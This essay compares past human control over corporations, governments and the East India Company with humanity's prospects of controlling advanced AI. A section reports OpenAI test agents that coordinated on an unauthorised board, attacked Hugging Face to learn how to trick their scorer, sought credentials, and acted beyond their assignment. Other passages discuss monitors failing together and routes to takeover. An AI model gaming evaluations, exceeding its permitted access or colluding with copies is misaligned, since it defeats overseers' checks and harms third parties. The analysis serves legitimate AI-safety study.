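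Owners could still remove the people who ran their companies. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5 per cent of the votes in Standard Oil of Indiana, asked its chairman to resign. The chairman refused, and all the directors supported him. After an expensive campaign, Rockefeller won 59 per cent of all the votes at the 1929 election of directors and removed the chairman. Means doubted that a less wealthy or famous man could have done this with such a small holding. In the same year, shareholders removed the managers of the Childs restaurant chain, who had allegedly tried to make their customers vegetarian.

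Later research has qualified this account. The economist Clifford Holderness reported in 2009 that 96 per cent of a sample of American public companies had a shareholder with at least 5 per cent of the stock. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, reviewed the historical research and found that ownership had never followed a single pattern. They still considered the separation of ownership and control a suitable starting point for studying American companies.

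Large investment funds have since made rebellion easier. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a fund with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares, won three board seats because much larger funds voted for its candidates. This fits Bowkis's account, since a few people got their way by winning over powerful institutions.

If Berle and Means were right that shareholders have little control over many large corporations, shareholders are a poor counterexample to Hinton. But managers would then be a better one, because the men who ran the Pennsylvania Railroad were also much less capable than the railroad. A defender of Hinton could reply that they ran it only through its own offices and rules, as a minister runs a ministry, but this comes close to saying that the railroad controlled itself.

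### Voters and policy

Political scientists have tried to measure how much voters influence what governments do. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the ninetieth percentile, using the latter as a stand-in for the economic elite. They also recorded which side powerful interest groups took, and whether the change happened within four years.

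When Gilens and Page looked at each group separately, policies with more support from average citizens were more likely to pass. When they put average citizens, the affluent and interest groups into one statistical model, the estimated influence of average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other groups neutral, a proposal had about a 30 per cent chance of passing whether few or many average citizens supported it. If support among the affluent rose from 20 to 80 per cent, its chance rose from 18 to 45 per cent.

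Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens often get what they want, but only because the affluent want it too. They acknowledged that their model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and that their "elite" had a household income of about 146,000 dollars, which is comfortable but not rich. They thought a better measure would have shown even more influence for the wealthy.

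Critics have focused on how similar the two income groups' opinions are, which makes it hard to tell whom politicians are following. The correlation is 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, created artificial data in which average citizens had a true weight of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. Gilens and Page's method still put average citizens' influence at practically zero in over 20 per cent of trials. In the real data, policy changed 47 per cent of the time when at least 80 per cent of median-income Americans wanted it to, and 52 per cent of the time when as many of the affluent did.

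Direct disagreements between the affluent and the middle class are also rare. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that majorities of the two groups wanted different things in only 185 of the 1,779 cases, according to Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016). In those 185 cases, the average gap in support was about 11 percentage points, and the affluent won only slightly more often than the middle class.

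Gilens had earlier reached a similar conclusion by looking only at policies on which income groups differed by more than ten points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this restriction creates Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data. Six imaginary proposals show how this can happen.

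| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 38% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 44% |
| D | 40% | 20% | 16% |
| E | 60% | 40% | 22% |
| F | 80% | 60% | 28% |

The affluent like proposals A to C more than the poor do, and the poor like D to F more. Within each set of three, an extra 20 points of support from either group goes with a 6-point higher chance of passing. But straight lines fitted to all six proposals show no relationship between support among the poor and the chance of passing, and a rise of almost 9 points in that chance for every extra 20 points of support among the affluent. An analyst who saw only these lines would conclude that politicians ignored the poor.

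The groups in the example still differ in one way, because proposals that the affluent like more pass more often. Enns finds the same in Gilens's data but doubts that it benefits the affluent. In 1986, for instance, 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. A better chance of passing hardly helps the affluent when most of them oppose the cut. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who discussed the paper with Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated …”?* (2026), accepted the statistical point but questioned how much it changes the political conclusion. He thinks most people who say that the rich rule mean that the rich have more influence, not that everybody else has none.

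Enns does not claim to show that politicians listen equally to all income groups. In his simulations, the opinions of rich and poor were so similar that politicians who followed only one group would have appeared to follow both. He therefore also analysed the public as a whole, and found that policies with more public support were more likely to pass, even after he accounted for interest groups' positions. He estimated that the public had at least as much influence as business groups.

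None of these surveys measures the influence of the very rich. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025), in *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United*, studied a 2010 Supreme Court decision that allowed unlimited independent spending on elections. After the decision, the share of campaign contributions from the top 1 per cent of donors tripled, and legislators' votes moved closer to the preferences of the wealthy, especially on taxes and spending.

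The public as a whole therefore seems to have some influence over the American government, though nobody has shown how that influence is divided among its members. Influence is weaker than control, and politicians may also have shaped the opinions they appear to follow. But voters can also dismiss a government, even though they know much less about most policies than its officials do. If the very rich had most of the influence, that would do little to support the case of Hinton's defenders, because a billionaire is also less capable than the United States government.

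### The British state and the East India Company

Governments have also gained control of organisations that knew more than they did. The East India Company, which London merchants founded in 1600, won the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces in 1765. Its officials knew the region's languages, taxes and rulers far better than ministers in London did. In the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000 men. A letter to India took about six months, so ministers waited a year or more for a reply.

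Parliament was able to start controlling the East India Company when the company ran short of money. After a famine in Bengal and a financial crisis in Europe, the company asked for help in 1772, and the government lent it £1.4 million on condition that it accept supervision. Over the next 85 years, the state took over the rest of the company's powers.

| Year | What the state gained | What the company kept |
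|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Copies of letters about revenue, government and war; the choice of the first governor-general and his council | Its trade and the daily government of its territories |
| 1784 | A Board of Control that could read the company's papers and change its orders on government and war | Its trade and most appointments |
| 1813 | An end to the company's monopoly of trade with India, except in tea | Its monopoly of trade with China |
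| 1833 | An end to all the company's trade | The administration of India, under the Board |
| 1853 | The right to appoint a third of the directors | The administration of India, under the Board |
| 1858 | The government of India and the company's army | A dividend for its shareholders |

The British state's early attempts to supervise the East India Company went badly. Three of the four councillors named in 1773 came from England and knew little about India. For two years they outvoted the governor-general, Warren Hastings, who had spent most of his career there, and the quarrel paralysed his government. The Board of Control did better because it could use the company's knowledge. The company kept detailed records of nearly everything it did, and its clerks in London drafted orders that the Board could alter.

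Distance still limited the Board's power, so ministers had more control over who governed India than over what he did there. The Act of 1784 called schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation". Yet Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, conquered large parts of the country while letters between him and London were still at sea. London replaced him in 1805 but kept most of the land.

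The company also influenced the people who were supposed to control it. Some of its shareholders and former officials sat in Parliament. In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill that would have handed the company to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The company campaigned against the bill. King George III pressed the House of Lords to reject it, then dismissed the ministers who had proposed it. The Act of 1784 was milder and left the company most of its power to appoint people.

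The state prevailed because the company needed things that only the state could provide, such as loans, naval protection and a charter that came up for renewal every twenty years. The directors and most of their wealth were in Britain, within reach of its courts. Rival merchants who wanted to trade with India gave members of Parliament information and a reason to end the monopoly. This supports Bowkis's view that it takes one powerful body to restrain another. As in Oppenheimer's case, the state's power to withhold something essential made up for its lack of expert knowledge.

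The British state did not match the East India Company's knowledge of India until 1858, when it took over the company's officials after a mutiny among the company's Indian soldiers had grown into a widespread and very bloody rebellion. Parliament could take 85 years to establish control because the company did not try to rule Britain. The people of India knew their own country better than either institution did, but they controlled neither and suffered most from the delay.

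## What to compare in the case of humanity and advanced AI

The British state could take control of the East India Company gradually because it was dealing with people, whom it could pay, dismiss and eventually employ itself. Whether humanity could control advanced AI in a similar way depends on who is counted on each side, and writers who disagree about this are often comparing different parties.

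LeCun pictures a person in charge of a staff of machines. Hinton compares one person with one far cleverer AI in his frog analogy, but he compares a population of AI systems with humanity when he discusses copies that share what they learn. Hanson and Grace add other AI systems to the human side of the comparison. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues ask how much control people would keep over states and firms in which AI did most of the work.

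| Parties | Who argues from this comparison | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One AI and one person | LeCun; Hinton, with his frog | The person may be less capable in knowledge and reasoning, so her control has to come from the AI's motives or from an institution behind her |
| One AI and human institutions | Hanson; Grace | The institutions have more force, money and knowledge, unless the AI is far beyond any person |
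| All AI copies and humanity | Hinton; AI Impacts, in the second species argument | People lose their advantage in numbers, and the copies may pool knowledge better |
| AI and humanity aided by other AI systems | Hanson; Grace; Narayanan and Kapoor | The gap stays small as long as the helpers really work for people |
| AI and the remainder of institutions whose work AI already does | Kulveit and colleagues | The institutions may be very capable while the people in them can do little without AI |

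An AI can be more capable than any one person and still less capable than a government, so two people who draw opposite conclusions may both be right if one compares the AI with individuals and the other compares it with governments.

### How many workers the chips could run

A single AI about as able as a gifted scientist would be in the pharmacologist's position, facing a state that employs thousands of other scientists. Grace argues that much depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total. They probably couldn't take over the world if together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations.

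*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025 by the research group Epoch AI, gives a rough idea of where AI stood between these extremes. It estimates that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 7 million people on tasks that its models can do. Epoch AI counted tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so by token count alone, GPT-5 did as much thinking as about 80 million people.

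But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour working day would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the chips could replace only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods to estimate 7 million people, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The estimate assumed that OpenAI ran its models on chips equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip. The whole world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If all of them had run GPT-5 equally well, they could have done the work of

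(16,000,000 ÷ 480,000) × 7 million ≈ 233 million people.

UN News (2026) reports a projection of 186 million unemployed people this year, or 4.9 per cent of the labour force. This implies a labour force of about 3.8 billion (186 million ÷ 0.049), of whom about 3.6 billion have jobs. There would then be about one digital worker for every fifteen human workers. Across Epoch AI's interval, the figure would range from one for every 270 human workers to almost three for each. These figures describe the hardware's capacity rather than its actual use, because many of the chips were training models or choosing which advertisements to show people.

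A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is that memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) if they all used the most capable models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, as many as 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so these agents could work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time workers. With cheap models, the upper bound rises to nearly 2 billion agents (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), which could work more than twice as many hours as everyone now in work. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, warn that delays in building data centres could postpone this.

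The number of human workers changes slowly. The UN projects that jobs in upper-middle-income countries will grow by 0.5 per cent this year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents more than quadrupled in a year. This growth may slow. According to Epoch AI, leading developers have expanded quickly partly because they used less than half of the world's AI chips. Once they use most of them, fourfold growth would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps a trillion dollars in 2027, and only an economy that AI had already transformed could afford that.

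Comparing hours of work leaves out speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at fifty times the speed of human thought. If a ministry took a week to answer such a system, each copy would have the equivalent of nearly a year to think, about as long as ministers in London once waited for a reply from India.

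Counting AI agents also leaves out what their labour is for. A hundred million agents that answer customers' questions threaten a state no more than a hundred million clerks do. Grace argues that the danger depends on how much of AI's thinking serves its own goals rather than the tasks people set. It also depends on how well copies of an AI can pool their work.

### Pooling among copies and agents

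Hinton thinks that copies of an AI pool knowledge far better than people do. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," he said in a talk reported by Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He added that if he learned a lot of quantum mechanics, explaining it to somebody else would be long and painful. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, which are the strengths of its connections. Copies that study different material can combine their changes to these numbers, so every copy learns from all of it.

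Copies of an AI model share what it learned in training, but when one copy solves a problem for a customer, the model's weights usually don't change. Other copies won't know the solution unless somebody passes it on in writing or trains the model again, so in daily use copies have to communicate much as people do.

A model needs colleagues less than a human expert does. A hospital has to pool knowledge because no doctor can learn all of medicine, but a single model can cover every branch of it. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) compares teams of agents with one agent that can draw on a library of skills. The single agent performed nearly as well as the teams, with far fewer tokens and less delay. It chose the right skill less reliably as the library grew, mainly when several skills were similar.

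Copies also share their mistakes. In the earlier example, averaging ten pharmacologists' estimates cut a typical error of 20 per cent to about 6 per cent, but only because their mistakes were independent. Suppose ten copies of one model make errors of the same size, but the errors correlate at 0.9 because the copies learned from the same data. The average is then off by about 19 per cent, and would still be off by about 19 per cent with a million copies.

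Researchers have begun to measure when teams of agents outperform a single one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares one agent with four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, the agents work separately and their results are combined. In a *centralised* team, a coordinating agent assigns the work and checks it. In a *decentralised* team, the agents talk directly to each other. A *hybrid* team has a coordinator, but its members can also talk to each other. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, and each arrangement had the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

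Teams of agents did much better than a single agent on some tasks and much worse on others. A centralised team did 81 per cent better in financial analysis, where different agents could work on different parts. In a planning game whose steps depended on one another, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. Decentralised teams were about 9 per cent better at finding information on the web. Once a single agent got more than about 45 per cent of a task right, adding others tended to lower the score. These results fit Steiner's account of human groups, which also gain most when they can divide the work.

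Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the information agents have to leave out when they communicate. A single agent can see its whole history, whereas each member of a team sees only its own part and short messages from the others. In long tasks, the members come to understand the situation differently, and agents build on each other's mistakes. Independent teams multiplied errors by 17, but centralised teams by only 4.4, because a coordinator, like someone who checks work in a ministry, caught many errors before they spread.

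*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit for teams of agents that all use the same model. With fairly large models, adding agents raised performance to a peak, after which scores fell sharply on reasoning tasks and less on knowledge tasks. With small models, every added agent lowered performance.

These experiments may understate what large numbers of AI workers could do. Kim and colleagues gave a team no more computing power than a single agent, so each member had less. That makes the comparison between arrangements fair, but a company with plenty of chips could give every agent as much computing power as the single agent had. The study's statistical model also explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, although it picked the best arrangement in 87 per cent of new cases. The results do show that a million copies of an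 AI are not automatically a million times as capable as one copy, or even better than one copy at every task.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of their hacking skills, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. In July 2026, about 1,200 of them pooled their work on an unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

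The agents' motives were narrow. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal answers. They joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assignment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that a few wanted particular solutions, or credentials and infrastructure that the group could share, and that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. So there is little sign that they wanted power for its own sake, but some sought resources to get a higher score, as instrumental convergence predicts.

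The speed at which the agents organised is more worrying. The king's guards in the earlier example obeyed because each feared that the others would not join him in disobeying. But more than fifty agents were using the board within a few hours of its first message, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent did much of the coordination. While active, it issued about a tenth of all assignments, which other agents divided further. In a random sample of thirty agents, nine had received work that originated with it. The agents also adopted signals for pausing or vetoing work. Within days they had a division of labour and shared records, two of the main things that make an institution more capable than its members.

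*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* reports that at least one agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Refusals like this by employees protect people from a corporation because it needs its workers, but a single agent's refusal matters much less when hundreds of other copies can do the same job.

The incident also shows how copies share errors. Within four hours the agents had a general way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. They did not rely on it, because they assumed that the scorer would check how each agent got its answer and fail any that had cheated. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not built. In experiments, human groups are good at rejecting wrong ideas, but these 1,200 agents, most of them running the same model, seem not to have rejected this one.

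The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report, and their data missed a small part of the agents' activity. The agents were also trying to pass a test, so the incident provides little evidence about whether AI systems would try to rule anybody. But comparing one AI with a whole state assumes that institutions will deal with AI systems one at a time, as they usually do with their human experts, and the incident is evidence against that assumption.

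### A proof that no mathematician had found

Having more people does not help with the kind of problem Grace described, on which a society can do no better than its best mathematician. The Riemann hypothesis was such a problem. It sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given value can differ from a standard estimate. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and generations of mathematicians failed to prove it, even though they could build on each other's work and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution.

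On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. According to his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

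In this part of mathematics, AI has helped to do what the whole human community could not, even with far more people and time. Pooling people's efforts did not make up for the missing ideas. But a mathematician working with an AI found the proof, so it is at least as good an example of what people can do with AI's help as of AI surpassing people.

Other people could confirm the result quickly. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Someone who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 24 years to read it all. The organisations that look after Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their statement that they had "full confidence" in it. A 76,000-line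 version, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also checked by computer, appeared on 25 November. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported the same day that a complete explanation for human readers was still missing.

People therefore know that the proof is correct without yet understanding all of it. They must confirm that its final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking program works, but neither requires understanding the ideas in between. If the minister had an inspector as reliable as this program, the consultant who fakes his results would gain nothing by cheating, however clever he was.

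Few of the questions that governments ask their advisers allow such a check.

| Question | What people can check in time | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is this proof correct? | Every step, by computer | Almost nothing |
| Does this software work? | Its results in tests, and any property that somebody has defined and proved | Its behaviour in cases that nobody considered |
| Will this drug cause harm in twenty years? | Its effects in short trials | Its long-term effects |
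| Will this threat prevent a war? | Whether the facts behind the advice are right | How the other side will react |
| Does this AI have the aims that its developers intended? | How it behaves in tests | How it will behave when it has more power, or when nobody is looking |

If an AI were as far ahead of people in strategy as Claude and Alpöge were in mathematics, a government could not judge its advice, just as Weber's tsar could not judge the advice of his ministries. The last question in the table matters most for control. Grace thinks AI systems that compete for jobs are at a serious disadvantage because people cannot verify their values, and employers may prefer a less capable worker they can trust. That preference protects people only while they are nearly as capable as the AI.

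### Humanity with AI on its side

Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that smart AIs "will have other AI competitors and humans will have AI advisors". He assumes that AI will develop like most earlier technologies, with many suppliers whose systems have similar abilities and improve gradually. He thinks one system is unlikely to leave all the others far behind, because somebody would have to find a few breakthroughs that improved almost every kind of mental work at once. Progress in a narrow field often comes in jumps, but combined progress across many fields is smoother.

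Grace also argues that people may never fall far behind the most independent AI systems if they always have tools that are about as good. In 2022, an AI that made pictures on its own initiative would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist using the picture generators of 2022. Grace lists some advantages that the independent system would keep. People may have no equivalent tool, a system that knows the final goal can fit each step to it, and a system can use its own ability more quickly than a person can use a tool. The extra speed matters a great deal in a fast-moving conflict but little for a large decision. Someone choosing a mortgage, for example, loses nothing by fetching a calculator.

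People may also give up this arrangement because it costs too much. RAND, a research organisation, compares a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which it can replace them completely. In this analysis, the Agent World's economy is three times larger by 2045. RAND assumes that developers have made the agents safe, which nobody has shown they can do. But a firm that expects such gains has a strong reason to stop waiting for its human staff.

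AI helpers are a useful check on other systems only if they don't fail together with those systems. Suppose an AI inspector misses one harmful plan in ten. Three inspectors whose mistakes are independent will all miss the same plan only once in a thousand cases, but three copies that overlook the same things will still miss one in ten, no better than a single inspector.

METR's investigation is a small trial of Hanson's idea. Its three investigators didn't have time to read over a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents were often unreliable, but with their help the investigators worked out what hundreds of other agents had done and why. OpenAI gave METR unusually generous access, which suggests that models from the same developer did at least some of the reading. It would be more reassuring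 if the agents doing the analysis had come from a different company than the agents being investigated.

Hanson finds it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into one system and so escape competition. The attack on Hugging Face shows that we cannot assume agents from a single company will compete with each other. It does not refute Hanson, because those agents came from one company and mostly from one model, while the competition he relies on as a check requires systems that different developers have built and trained in different ways.

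### When AI does the institution's own work

Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could gradually lose power without any AI rebelling. They argue that states and firms serve people partly out of need. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a firm needs workers and customers, so neither can ignore their wishes for long. Competition pushes institutions to replace people with AI wherever AI is cheaper or better. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to look after them, even if voting and ownership continue on paper. Losses in one area also lead to losses in others. For example, the owners of firms run by AI may use their profits to change the law, and voters who no longer earn wages have fewer means to resist.

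The same counting problem arises on a larger scale with humanity and advanced AI. A state with AI in its ministries may be more capable than any state in history, in both the narrow and broad senses. But when we ask whether the state can control its AI, we should exclude the AI's contribution from the state's capability.

Suppose a tax office has a thousand clerks who each process ten returns a day, for a total of 10,000. It introduces AI, keeps fifty clerks and still processes 10,000 returns a day. Nobody outside notices a difference, but without the AI the office can now process only 500. If the minister comes to suspect that the AI favours certain taxpayers, switching it off will stop 95 per cent of the work. She might get the old clerks back in the first year, but after ten years hardly anybody will remember how to do the job.

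AI companies are among the first institutions in this position. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI now writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still need a person to steer or contribute. The company would probably slow down a lot without AI, but its staff still seem to decide most of what the AI does. Their ability to correct it depends on how well they understand code they did not write.

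Some historical evidence supports the argument. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from taxpayers and tend to be less democratic, although political scientists dispute how much of this is due to oil. Weber's remark about slaves counts against the argument, because it implies that power doesn't depend only on being needed. Pensioners, for example, keep their votes and incomes although few employers need them. But laws, courts and working relatives protect pensioners. If AI did the work of both the courts and the relatives, it is less clear who would insist on the pensioners' rights.

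For now, AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Hinton suggested that a superior digital intelligence might "keep us around for a while to keep the power stations running", but perhaps not after that. People can use this dependence to control AI, as the British state used the company's need for loans and naval protection, but only while AI depends on them more than they depend on it.

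### What each side would have to show

The right comparison changes as AI develops. While there are only a few systems of roughly human ability, each doing a separate job, a state's relationship to them is like its relationship to its pharmacologists, and it makes sense to compare one AI with human institutions. Once companies run large populations of agents, the comparison should be between all the copies of a model and the institution in charge of them, including any AI the institution can use as a check. The events of July 2026 belong to this stage. If AI later does most of the work in ministries, armies and firms, it should be compared with what people could still do without it. Fields will reach these stages at different times, and programming is further along than policing.

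To show that LeCun's precedent applies, his supporters would need evidence that AI systems keep a contented employee's motives when many copies work together and could act on their own. Researchers could plant misconduct in a large team of agents and measure how many join in, refuse or report it. Supporters of Hanson's view would need to show that when one developer's systems inspect another developer's stronger systems, they reliably catch failures on questions where people cannot check the answer.

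Superiority in mathematics does not give an AI control over anybody, so Hinton's supporters would need to show a similar advantage in abilities that bring power, such as persuasion and strategy. They would also need a reason to expect that systems from rival developers will act together, or that one of them will outgrow the rest before anybody can respond. Kulveit and colleagues need neither claim, but they have to show that institutions which no longer need people will stop serving them, and that people will not notice and reverse course in time. An institution could get some early evidence on this last point by switching off its AI for a week and recording which work stopped.
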